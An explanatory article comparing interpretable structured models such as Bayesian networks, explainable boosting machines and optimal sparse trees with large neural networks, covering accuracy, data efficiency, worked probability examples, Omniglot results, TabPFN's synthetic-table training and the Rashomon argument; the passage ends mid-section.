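# Interpretable structured models and large neural networks: accuracy, data, speed and limits on capability

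## The two kinds of model and how they are compared

A structured model is a mathematical model whose variables and connections people chose, or one that people can read, such as a short list of rules. A large neural network is a model with millions to trillions of learned numbers whose roles nobody assigned. Both kinds learn from data and make predictions, often about the same things. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains credit models by logistic regression, which uses a fixed formula to turn a weighted sum of named inputs into a probability. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the company cited interpretability as a reason for this choice. Most systems that write text or recognise photographs are large neural networks.

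In both kinds of model, the parameters are the numbers set during fitting. A loan officer could explain what each parameter in a credit score means, such as the number of points deducted for each late payment. But a large neural network has a great many parameters, called weights, and the effect of each one depends on all the others.

Most real models fall somewhere between these ends. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) describes a spectrum from engineering simulators, in which every intermediate result means something, to abstract models that are hard to read but still predict well. Mixtures are common. Pearl and Russell (2010) point out in *Bayesian Networks* that a designer can draw a diagram of causes by hand and then put a neural network inside one of its nodes. Probabilistic circuits, which are networks of sums and products built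 for exact probability calculations, were designed to fall in the middle. So the useful question about a model is how much of its structure people fixed before fitting it.

### The main families

An additive model adds a separate contribution from each input to a baseline: prediction = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ). Each f is a curve, so a model of heart disease might have one plot for age and another for cholesterol. Together the plots show the whole model, which is why *DNAMite* (2024), a paper on additive models for survival times, classes additive models as "glass-box". The explainable boosting machine, which *InterpretML* (2019) introduced, learns the curves by adding up many small corrections. It can also include terms for pairs of inputs.

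A decision tree sorts each case by a series of questions, such as whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150. The case follows one path from the root to a leaf, and the leaf holds the prediction.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with no loops. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it. Each variable has a small table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values.

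A hidden Markov model applies the same idea to a sequence. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Hidden Markov Models*, illustrate it with a diary that records how many ice creams its owner ate each day of a summer whose weather records are lost. The hidden state is the weather, hot or cold. In their example, the chance of three ice creams is 0.4 on a hot day and 0.1 on a cold one. The model assumes that each day's weather depends only on the previous day's weather, and that the number of ice creams eaten each day depends only on that day's weather.

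A probabilistic program is an ordinary computer program with two extra instructions, one that draws a random value and one that records an observation. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) gives a four-line example that flips two fair coins, observes that at least one came up heads, and returns both. The program defines a probability distribution over its possible return values, and in this example each of the three remaining outcomes has probability one third.

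A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function and feeds the result to the next layer. Fitting usually starts from random weights. It then repeatedly measures the error on some training examples and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. This procedure does not require any unit to represent something that has a name.

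The two kinds of model get their knowledge from different sources, as in the case of reading captchas, the distorted strings of letters that websites use to keep out bots. To read them with a neural network, according to van de Meent and colleagues, a developer gathers a very large number of captchas, labels them by hand and trains the network to map image to text. With a probabilistic program, the developer writes a generator that produces captchas in the same style, then computes which strings could have produced a given image. The second approach requires someone who knows how captchas are made, and a lot of computation for each image.

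The two also differ in which questions they can answer. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, observes that a neural classifier learns one conditional probability, that of the label given the inputs. Ask it to fill in a missing input from the other inputs and it has no sensible way to do so. A Bayesian network represents all its variables jointly, so in principle it covers any such question, but Peharz calls models of this sort easy to represent and "hard to run". (Neural networks that represent a full joint distribution do exist. General questions are hard for them too.)

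### A worked example

The standard teaching example has five variables: the season, whether the sprinkler is on, whether it rains, whether the pavement is wet and whether it is slippery. Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, gives the season four values. If the season is only summer or winter, every variable has two possible values and the counting is simpler.

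Five yes/no variables have 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A complete table of their probabilities needs only 31 numbers, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The same 31 can be counted one variable at a time. Each variable needs one number for every combination of the variables before it, so the season takes 1, the sprinkler 2, rain 4, wetness 8 and slipperiness 16.

The network has arrows from season to sprinkler and rain, from sprinkler and rain to wet, and from wet to slippery. It needs 11 numbers. The values below are invented.

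| Variable | Parents | Numbers needed | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | none | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sprinkler on | season | 2 | 0.6 in summer, 0.1 in winter |
| Rain | season | 2 | 0.1 in summer, 0.5 in winter |
| Wet | sprinkler, rain | 4 | 0.99 with both, 0.9 with sprinkler only, 0.9 with rain only, 0 with neither |
| Slippery | wet | 2 | 0.7 if wet, 0.05 if dry |

Inference is using a fitted model to calculate the probability of one variable given others. Suppose someone slips and we want the probability that the sprinkler is on. Averaging over the two seasons, the chance of sprinkler and rain together is 0.055, of sprinkler alone 0.295, of rain alone 0.245 and of neither 0.405. The chance of a slippery pavement in those four cases is 0.6935, 0.635, 0.635 and 0.05. (The first is 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.05.) Multiplying the two chances in each case and adding the results gives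 0.401 for a slippery pavement, of which 0.225 comes from the two cases with the sprinkler on. The probability that the sprinkler is on is therefore 0.225 / 0.401, or about 0.56, up from 0.35 before anyone slipped.

If we then learn that it is raining, the probability that the sprinkler is on falls to about 0.20. Rain already explains the slippery pavement, so the pavement is no longer much evidence that the sprinkler is on. Pearl and Russell call this pattern "explaining away".

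The network can also distinguish observing an event from causing it, provided its arrows run from real causes to their effects. Seeing the sprinkler on raises the probability of summer from 0.5 to about 0.86. Turning it on by hand gives no information about the season, so Pearl and Russell represent that act by deleting the arrow from season to sprinkler.

The saving of 20 numbers comes entirely from the assumptions that the missing arrows represent. Once the season is known, rain gives no information about the sprinkler (2 numbers saved). Season affects wetness only through sprinkler and rain (4 saved). Slipperiness depends only on wetness (14 saved). The saving is far larger in bigger networks. Fisher (2019) calculates that a network of 30 yes/no variables with at most five parents each needs at most 960 numbers, while the full table needs more than a billion.

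When an assumption is false, the model gives wrong answers, and more data will not correct them. Pearl and Russell mention freezing, which would require a direct arrow from season to slippery. Suppose a pavement with no water on it is slippery 5% of the time in summer and, because of ice, 40% of the time in winter. The 11-number network has only one number for the probability that a dry pavement is slippery. Fitting sets it to an average weighted by how often the pavement is dry in each season, about 0.24. That is nearly five times the true rate in summer and much too low in winter. More data only brings the estimate closer to 0.24. Adding the arrow fixes the error and brings the total to 13 numbers, but somebody has to notice that it is missing.

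### Accuracy, data and cost

The simplest measure of accuracy is the error rate, the share of cases a model gets wrong. It ignores confidence, so forecasts of 51% and 99% count the same if both fall on the right side of 50%. Log loss, which takes confidence into account, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. A 90% forecast therefore has a loss of 0.11 if it comes true and 2.30 if it does not. The Brier score, another common choice, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

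Log loss and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, meaning that the average penalty is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones. If an event has a true probability of 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and a forecast of 1.0 has 0.30. The Brier score squares the difference between forecast and outcome. The absolute difference is not a proper scoring rule, because it gives the accurate forecast an expected penalty of 0.42 and the exaggerated one only 0.30. The choice of scoring rule matters most when someone acts on the probability itself, as with a medical risk or a chance of rain.

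Data needs are harder to put into one number, so they are usually shown with a learning curve, which plots error on new cases against the number of training examples. *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks* remarks that fewer parameters generally make learning easier, and the sprinkler example shows why. The Bayesian network estimates "slippery if dry" from all dry days, which are 46% of days. The full table needs a separate estimate for summer days when the sprinkler is on and it rains but the pavement is dry. With the invented numbers, that happens on about three days in ten thousand. But if a model is missing an arrow, its learning curve flattens out early, above the error that a more flexible model could eventually reach. The two curves can cross, so the model that is more accurate with 500 examples may be less accurate with 500,000.

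A model takes work or computing time at three stages, and different people often supply it. Design is the human work before fitting. For a Bayesian network, according to *Belief Networks*, a chapter of artint.info's online textbook, the designer must decide which variables matter, what values they take, which arrows join them and how each variable depends on its parents. Fitting is the computation that sets the parameters, and prediction is the computation for each new case. A model that is fast at one stage can be slow at another. An explainable boosting machine predicts very quickly, by looking up values on its curves and adding them, but Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, found it much slower to fit than plainer readable models. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe design work that is easy to overlook.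 They say that anyone who builds a readable model invariably discovers faults in the data, and that fixing them delays the project but improves the model.

### What interpretability means

Researchers have no agreed way to measure interpretability. Billa and colleagues fitted sixteen readable methods to 216 datasets and used proxies such as tree size rather than scoring how readable the results were. Measuring interpretability is hard partly because the word covers several properties. Lipton separates three that concern how a model works.

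Simulatability, in Lipton's terms, means that a person can run the whole model by hand in reasonable time. The sprinkler network qualifies, since the calculation above takes a few lines. Decomposability means that a person can understand each part of the model. The sprinkler network qualifies here too, because an observer could check each of its 11 numbers. Algorithmic transparency means that a person can understand the fitting procedure. With complete records, fitting the sprinkler network only requires counting, for example to find the share of summer days with the sprinkler on. For linear models, training has been proven to reach a single best solution. Deep networks have no such guarantee, and *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) counts their lack of a unique solution against them.

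*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three properties as nested, so that any model a person can run by hand also has the other two. That seems wrong on Lipton's definitions, because a neural network with two hidden units is easy to run by hand, but its units need not mean anything. Conversely, every part of an additive model with a hundred curves is clear, but nobody can hold the whole model in mind. Papers also use the terms differently. Billa and colleagues credit nearest-neighbour prediction, which copies the answers of the most similar stored cases, with algorithmic transparency because the route from input to output can be inspected, whereas Lipton uses the term to describe training.

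A model's form therefore does not determine whether people can understand it. Lipton argues that a deep enough decision tree, or a linear model with enough inputs, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A model's parts can also mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. A familiar label on a part may create only an illusion of understanding it. One remedy is to test people's understanding, as *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) did with a survey. Respondents picked a formula's output from several choices and answered questions about how the formula behaves as one variable changes.

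Understanding a model's parts has practical uses. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that kept them alive. In an additive model, asthma has its own term, and a doctor can see that it wrongly lowers the predicted risk.

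All of this concerns models that people read directly, where the model is its own explanation. A post-hoc explanation is a separate account of an unreadable model, produced after the model exists, and it can be wrong about that model. LIME fits a simple model to the complicated one's behaviour around a single case, and SHAP divides a prediction into shares for each input. *DNAMite* calls both inexact.

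Rudin and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a commercial system used in American courts to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret. The news organisation ProPublica built an approximation in which race was an important variable, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race beyond what age and criminal history would account for. Rudin and colleagues consider this a mistake, because a variable can matter in the approximation without mattering in the original. COMPAS is unreadable because its owner keeps it secret, so publishing it might be enough to make it readable, whereas publishing a large neural network would not be enough.

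Lipton is more favourable to post-hoc explanations. A diagnostic model that shows a doctor similar past cases can be helpful even if it doesn't show how it works, and people's accounts of their own decisions are also post-hoc explanations.

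## How built-in structure reduces the data a model needs

The sprinkler network needs less data because it uses one probability that a dry pavement is slippery, rather than a separate one for each season. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the true probability varies by season and how many days of data are available.

An estimate made from a limited sample can be wrong because of variance or bias. Variance is how much the estimate would change if the model were refitted to fresh samples. Bias is the gap between the average of those refitted estimates and the truth. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. Estimating more parameters from the same data raises the variance, and a false assumption adds bias.

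Assuming that two seasons share the same rate can reduce error when data are limited, even if the assumption is slightly false. Suppose a dry pavement is slippery on 5% of summer days and 9% of winter days, and an observer records n dry days in each season. Separate estimates for the two seasons are unbiased, with an average squared error of 0.065/n. A single pooled estimate uses twice as many days, which halves the variance to 0.032/n. However, it converges to 7%, which is two percentage points off in both seasons, and this bias adds 0.0004 to the squared error however many days are recorded. The pooled estimate is more accurate up to about 81 days per season: its error is 0.0020 against 0.0032 at 20 days, and 0.00046 against 0.00013 at 500. If winter ice raises the second rate to 40%, as in the earlier example, the separate estimates are more accurate by the third day.

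### Naive Bayes and logistic regression

Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, analyzed this trade-off for two methods of sorting cases into two classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. Naive Bayes counts how often each input occurs in each class, such as how often the word "prize" appears in spam. It then multiplies the resulting probabilities as if the inputs were independent within a class. Drawn as a Bayesian network, it has an arrow from the class to every input and no other arrows. Logistic regression doesn't assume independence and adjusts its weights directly until they separate the classes well. Both methods compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, so they differ only in how they set the weights.

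With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes, because it finds the best weighted sum of the inputs and naive Bayes may choose a different one. To get close to the error it would reach with unlimited data, logistic regression needs a number of examples roughly proportional to n, the number of inputs. Ng and Jordan proved that, under certain conditions, naive Bayes gets close to its own unlimited-data error with a number of examples proportional only to log n.

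The number of cases naive Bayes needs grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs because it estimates each probability separately, by counting. With m cases of a class, the chance that one estimated proportion is off by more than 0.1 is at most 2e^(−0.02m), which falls exponentially as m grows. A model with n inputs has 2n proportions to estimate, so the chance that at least one is off by that much is at most 4n·e^(−0.02m). Keeping that bound below 5% takes about 335 cases of each class for 10 inputs, 450 for 100 and 565 for 1,000, or about 115 more for each tenfold increase in inputs.

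Predictions can be inaccurate even when each estimate is accurate, because a thousand small errors can add up. Ng and Jordan show that this does little harm if a fixed share of the inputs carries information about the class and the inputs are not too strongly correlated. The total evidence then also grows with the number of inputs, so few cases lie near the threshold.

The independence assumption can cause errors when inputs overlap. Say that half of all patients are ill, that one test result is four times as common among the ill, and that another is twice as common among the healthy. The odds are 2 to 1 that a patient with both results is ill. Suppose the hospital's database repeats the second result in three columns. Naive Bayes counts it three times and puts the odds at 2 to 1 that the patient is healthy, and it makes the same error even after training on a million records. Logistic regression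 can avoid the error by dividing the weight of one result among the three columns.

Ng and Jordan tested the prediction on 15 public datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each. Naive Bayes was usually more accurate with few training examples, and logistic regression usually matched or overtook it as the number grew. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mostly on datasets too small to show whether it eventually would. They did not shrink logistic regression's weights towards zero, a common practice that lowers its variance, so naive Bayes's advantage with few examples may be smaller in practice.

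An older analysis by Efron found only a slight difference in efficiency between logistic regression and a method that, like naive Bayes, models the inputs. Ng and Jordan point out that the method Efron analysed allows every pair of inputs to be correlated, so it needs on the order of n examples just to estimate the correlations. The saving in data therefore comes from assuming independence, not from modelling the inputs alone.

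In *Taxonomic Networks*, Wang, Haarer and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with trees of categories. They built one version that learns by updating averages, another that learns like a neural network, and a way to translate between them. The averaging version learned more efficiently from little data. With the full training sets, both reached about 96% accuracy on handwritten digits, but the neural version was more accurate on pictures of clothes (87% to 84%) and on small colour photographs, where both did poorly (38% to 34%).

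### Handwritten characters as drawing programs

In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) gave their model a much more specific assumption than independence, an account of how people write. They collected Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and tested how well a model could recognise a new character after one example.

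Their model is a probabilistic program that draws. It produces a new character as follows:

1. Choose the number of pen strokes, and the number of smaller movements in each stroke.
2. Build each stroke from a library of basic movements, where the choice of each movement depends on the one before.
3. Turn the movements into curves by choosing their exact shape and size.
4. Choose how each stroke relates to earlier ones. It can start on its own, at the beginning or end of an earlier stroke, or somewhere along it.

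The result is a recipe for drawing the character. To produce one drawing, the program adds some wobble to the strokes, shifts and stretches the whole character, and lays down ink.

The team set the program's probabilities from 964 background characters in 30 alphabets, using recordings of the pen movements as well as the images. Given one image of an unfamiliar character, the program searches for recipes that could have produced it and keeps the best few. To judge whether a second image shows the same character, it refits those recipes to the second image and calculates how probable that image is.

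In the test, people and models saw one image of a new character and had to find its match among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. People were wrong 4.5% of the time and the drawing model 3.3%. A standard convolutional network, the usual type for images, was wrong 13.5% of the time, and one designed for this kind of task 8.0%. The drawing model's error rate rose to 14.0% when Lake and colleagues restricted it to a single stroke per character, and to 11.0% when they instead removed what it had learned about how drawings of one character vary.

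Part of the drawing model's advantage may have come from the pen recordings, since the networks had only the images. But the model also needed far less background data. With five alphabets instead of 30, its error rate was still only about 4%, while the standard network's rose to about 23%.

Neural networks have since passed the original score. *Local Contrast Learning* (2018) reports 98.92% accuracy after training on the same 964 characters. In *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021), Polis and Ilin reached 97.5% with a network that compares regions of the two images pair by pair. The standard test has 400 trials, so their network made only about three fewer mistakes than the drawing model. When they also required the 20 answers in each round to be different, it made no mistakes.

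Results differ when the background set is small. The table gives error rates for the same test. The figures for prototypical networks, which learn to place images of the same character close together, come from *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), a progress report by Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum.

| Method | Errors, 30 background alphabets | Errors, 5 background alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | not tested |
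| Drawing model | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% |
| Polis and Ilin's network | 2.5% | 21% |
| The same, with rotated copies | 1.75% | 4.9% |

For the last row, Polis and Ilin added copies of each background character rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and treated each copy as a new character. This nearly closed the gap. Lake and colleagues consider such copies an unrealistic aid, because most people learn to read and write only one or a few alphabets. Adding the copies also introduces the assumption that a rotated character is a plausible new one, through the training data rather than a change to the model.

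The drawing model can also generate new examples of a character. Human judges who compared these with people's examples identified the machine's 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Neural networks have also come close to human performance on this task. In *Latent Representation Matters*, Boutin, Mukherji and colleagues (2024) scored one-shot drawings by how recognisable and original they were, and judged the gap between people and machines "almost closed". Their best networks were trained with extra penalties that shaped how the networks represent drawings. These networks saw only one example of each new category, but their training set had 275,000 drawings, 500 in each of 550 other categories.

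Other systems mix the two approaches. *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (2020) keeps the stroke-by-stroke program and puts neural networks inside it. *Bridging Vision, Language, and Mathematics* (2025) describes a network that converts an image of a character into a program of curves. After training only on modern Chinese characters, the network could also reconstruct ancient oracle bone script.

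### Predicting which gamble people choose

In psychology, the structured models are often theories that researchers devised by hand. For nearly 300 years, researchers have tried to predict how people choose between gambles, such as a sure $10 and a 50% chance of $25. In expected utility theory, people replace each payoff with a subjective value, multiply that value by the payoff's probability and add up the results. In prospect theory, people also replace each probability with a subjective weight, so a 1% chance may count for more than 1%.

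Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected people's choices on 9,831 such problems, compared with fewer than 300 in the largest earlier dataset. They then fitted a series of models, each with fewer restrictions than the last. In the most restricted, a neural network learned the shape of u(x) but the formula stayed fixed. In a less restricted model, the value of a gamble could be any function of its payoffs and probabilities. The final model was an unrestricted network that took in both gambles and predicted the choice directly. The team trained each model on increasing shares of about 9,000 problems and tested it on about 1,000 others.

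When data was as limited as in earlier experiments, the hand-built theories generally predicted better than the networks. The best of them, BEAST, which combines expected value with several kinds of mental simulation, fell behind the unrestricted network as the data grew. Looser versions of the theories needed less data than the unrestricted network to improve on the hand-built ones. After training on about a quarter of the problems, a learned utility function, u(x), predicted better than every curve researchers had proposed, and it had much the same shape as those curves.

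The amount of data also changed how the theories ranked. Cumulative prospect theory, the most popular modern version, beat the plainer version on datasets the size of those in earlier experiments but did slightly worse on the full dataset. Peterson and colleagues think its advantage on smaller datasets explains its popularity.

On the full dataset, the model with a learned u(x) identified the more popular gamble in 81.4% of problems, learned prospect theory in 82.3% and the unrestricted network in 84.8%. The team then looked at where the theories failed and built a readable replacement. It has two curves for payoffs and two for probabilities, and small networks set the mix for each problem. If one gamble is better in every outcome, the model uses a fixed probability instead. It scored 84.2%, nearly matching the unrestricted network, and needed less data. Anyone can plot the four curves, and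 one of them shows the familiar greater weight on losses than on gains. The networks that mix the curves are harder to read, but the largest and smallest payoffs and their spread largely predict which payoff curve gets more weight.

The flexible network was useful even to someone who wanted a readable theory, because it showed how far existing theories fell short of the accuracy that was possible. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to two-player games and predicted choices in more than 2,400 of them more accurately than existing theories did.

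### Putting the structure into the training data

The rotated characters gave a network a small assumption through its training examples. McCoy and Griffiths tried to transfer a whole set of assumptions this way in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025). They started with a Bayesian model by Yang and Piantadosi that learns formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as the set containing AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The model builds rules from a short list of operations, such as joining two pieces or repeating a piece. Its prior, the probability it gives each rule before any data arrive, favours short rules.

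McCoy and Griffiths drew thousands of languages at random from this prior. For each one, they copied a neural network, trained the copy on some strings from the language and tested it on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn that language better. The network learned only from languages that the Bayesian model's prior generated, never from the model's answers. This differs from the usual form of distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs.

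The distilled network learned 56 languages that were new to it from about as few examples as the Bayesian learner needed, while an ordinary network needed about ten times as many. It was also faster, taking at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days. This speed made it practical to train the network on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children, far too many for the Bayesian learner. After this training, the distilled network handled recursion, in which phrases nest inside phrases, better than an ordinary network did.

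In a comment on McCoy and Griffiths's paper, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) dispute that the prior was transferred at all. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data throughout learning. McCoy and Griffiths changed only the network's starting weights, and they stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the data on the smaller training sets that the comment examined. When Well and colleagues trained one of the published networks for longer, it overfitted on all 56 languages, becoming better on the training strings and worse on new ones. They also object that the original score counts only the 25 most common strings of a language, many of which also appear in the training data.

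The clearest test uses strings with some number of A's followed by equally many B's. The Bayesian learner finds the rule from 1,000 examples and so handles any length. With the same number of examples, none with more than 16 A's, the network predicted the end of the string correctly up to 38 A's and failed from there on. Training it on 100,000 strings raised the limit only to 45, but a copy trained on ten strings, none with more than four A's, predicted it correctly up to 51. The distilled starting weights therefore seem to carry some ability to count well beyond the training lengths, but not the exact rule.

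### How TabPFN learns from invented tables

TabPFN, from Prior Labs, applies the same idea to tables. It is a tabular foundation model, a pretrained network that takes a whole training table as input and predicts new rows without refitting. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes how the company generates artificial tables to train the model. For each table, a program picks the number of rows and columns, then draws a random diagram of causes, like that of a Bayesian network. It gives random values to the variables without parents and computes each of the others from its parents, using a randomly chosen formula and some noise. Finally, it picks some variables as inputs and one as the target.

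The sprinkler network, for example, could generate a table of 500 days with columns for season, rain and slipperiness, where slipperiness is the target. The neural network receives some rows complete and others with the target hidden, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to improve its guesses for the hidden cells. Training then continues with a table from a different diagram. The training data for TabPFN-3 came to more than 8 trillion tokens, the small units in which developers measure training data.

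When a user supplies a real table, the network compares each new row with the complete rows and outputs probabilities for the missing target, without changing its weights. If the training penalty is a proper scoring rule, the best output is an average over all the generators that could have produced the table, weighted by how plausible each one is. This is Bayesian inference with the generating program as the prior, and the network approximates it. Training a network once to give fast approximate answers about a structured model is called amortised inference.

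A user with 200 patients therefore starts with a model that has already learned from a huge number of synthetic tables. Whether that helps depends on how well the generator of those tables matches real data. An earlier version of TabPFN handled rapidly oscillating patterns poorly, so Prior Labs changed the formulas in the generator. It also added generators for data with locations and dates. The newest version ranks first on several public benchmarks. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports tuning the generator towards wide tables, grouped rows and columns with very many categories, where conventional models had often been ahead.

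Synthetic tables have not captured everything a model can learn from real ones. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a variant that was trained further on 43 real tables and predicted better than the version trained only on synthetic ones.

### What stays readable

After this move, the assumptions are still readable, but in the generator rather than the trained network. McCoy and Griffiths can list the operations in their prior, and an engineer at Prior Labs can inspect the diagram and formulas behind any invented table. The trained network is much harder to read. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters and no accompanying list of assumptions. Someone can read the generator to see what the network had the chance to learn, but what it learned can differ, as the counting test shows.

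The models also differ in what they return for a particular dataset. Lake and colleagues' model returns stroke-by-stroke instructions for drawing a new character, and Yang and Piantadosi's learner returns a rule. TabPFN returns predictions but no diagram of causes for the user's table, even though every table in its basic training was generated from such a diagram. For classification, TabPFN-3 computes its probabilities as a weighted average of the known labels in the table, so in principle a user could list the rows with the most weight. However, the weights come from comparing long lists of learned numbers that have no names.

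Prior Labs offers SHAP values for TabPFN and plots of how its predictions change with one input. These are post-hoc explanations and have the same limits as they do for any large network. Prior Labs can also train a small network or a set of decision trees to imitate TabPFN on one dataset, which makes predictions faster but not necessarily easier to understand.

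## Accuracy on tables: trees and additive models against networks

Banks, hospitals and insurers keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each customer or patient and a column for each named input. Readable models are most likely to match large networks on this kind of data, because the columns are already meaningful. A credit model, for example, is given the number of late payments, whereas a network that classifies photographs has to build useful features out of pixels.

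This section mainly compares two readable models, the explainable boosting machine and the optimal sparse tree, with neural networks and boosted trees. A boosted-tree model, such as LightGBM, XGBoost or CatBoost, adds up the predictions of hundreds of small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the trees before it. A person could read any one of these trees, but not the combined model.

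### Fitting an explainable boosting machine

An explainable boosting machine uses the additive formula plus a few terms for pairs of inputs:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

For a yes/no question the score is the log-odds, and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). The fitting procedure builds the curves a little at a time:

1. Set every curve to zero, so that every case gets the baseline b.
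2. Take one input, such as late payments. Work out how far the current predictions are off, and fit a tiny tree to those errors using that input alone.
3. Shrink the tree's output, for example to a hundredth, and add it to that input's curve.
4. Recompute the errors and do the same for the next input. After the last input, go back to the first, and continue for thousands of rounds until the error on held-out cases stops falling.
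5. Freeze the curves. Find the pairs of inputs that would explain the most remaining error, and fit a small grid of values for each of the best pairs in the same way.

Suppose 45% of past borrowers with two or more late payments defaulted, compared with 15% of the rest and 23% overall. The baseline predicts 23% for everyone, which is 22 points too low for the first group and 8 points too high for the second. The first tree on late payments separates the two groups, and the procedure raises the curve slightly for the first and lowers it slightly for the second. Nearly all of the error remains when the procedure moves to the next input.

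The small steps matter when inputs are correlated, as when people who pay late often also owe a lot. If the procedure removed all the error it could with late payments before turning to debt, the curve for late payments would include part of the effect of debt. Alternating between the two in small steps builds both curves together, so the result depends less on the order of the columns.

The trees that use only late payments are each a step function of late payments, so their sum is too, and the software plots it as a single curve. Thousands of trees therefore reduce to one plot per input and a few heat maps for pairs of inputs, which together describe the model exactly. Ordinary boosted trees don't reduce this way, because a single tree can split on several inputs.

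Here is how the terms add up for an invented loan applicant:

| Term | Applicant's value | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −1.2 |
| Late payments | 2 | +0.9 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 80% | +0.6 |
| Length of credit history | 15 years | −0.5 |
| Late payments and history together | 2, 15 years | −0.2 |
| Total | | −0.4 |

A score of −0.4 corresponds to a default probability of 40%. If the same applicant had no late payments, the late-payment term might be −0.3 and the pair term zero, which would give a total of −1.4 and a probability of 20%. A loan officer can therefore see that the late payments raised the applicant's predicted probability of default by 20 percentage points.

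An explainable boosting machine's formula has no term that combines three inputs. If the effect of debt depends on both age and income, the model can only approximate that effect with terms for pairs of inputs.

### Fitting an optimal sparse tree

The usual procedure for growing a decision tree is greedy. It picks the question that lowers the error most at that step, splits the cases, and repeats this within each branch without revising earlier choices. This can fail badly when two questions are useful only together. For example, suppose a drug cures men and harms women, so that only treated men and untreated women recover. Neither sex nor treatment alone predicts recovery, which gives a greedy procedure no basis for choosing either, although the two together predict it exactly.

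An optimal sparse tree comes from a search over whole trees. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the quantity to minimise:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

λ is the penalty added to a tree's error for each leaf, and a lower total score is better. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf has to lower the error by at least one percentage point to justify its penalty. A tree with three leaves and 28% error scores 0.31, which is better than the 0.32 of a tree with six leaves and 26% error. If λ is halved to 0.005, the larger tree is better, with a score of 0.29 against 0.295.

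There are too many trees to try them all, so the search rules out most of them by proof. For example, if it has found a tree that scores 0.31 at λ = 0.01, it can discard every tree with 31 or more leaves, because the penalty for the leaves alone would be at least 0.31. Similar bounds apply to partly built trees. When no remaining tree can beat the best one found, the best one found is optimal for the training data.

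Rudin's example is a list of rules, which is similar to a sparse tree. A program called CORELS learned the list from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The second rule fully explains the prediction for a 22-year-old with two prior offences. According to Rudin, the list is about as accurate on these data as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

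Searching for the best tree mostly makes trees smaller, not more accurate. Billa and colleagues compared greedy trees of depth six or less with optimal sparse trees on 79 yes/no datasets. The greedy trees were slightly more accurate, but the optimal ones had far fewer nodes.

### The Rashomon argument

Rudin calls it a myth that the most accurate model must be unreadable. She argues that readable models might do as well because many different models can describe some datasets about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this effect after Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give entirely different accounts of the same crimes.

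*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the Rashomon set of a class of models, such as all trees of a certain depth, as every model in the class whose training error is at most a chosen margin θ above the lowest in the class. If the best tree gets 28% of training cases wrong and θ is 0.01, the set contains every tree that gets at most 29% wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set.

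Rudin starts from the claim that many models are nearly tied because data are finite. With 3,500 test cases, a measured accuracy of 72% varies by about 0.8 points either way by chance alone, so we cannot tell from the data which of two close models is better.

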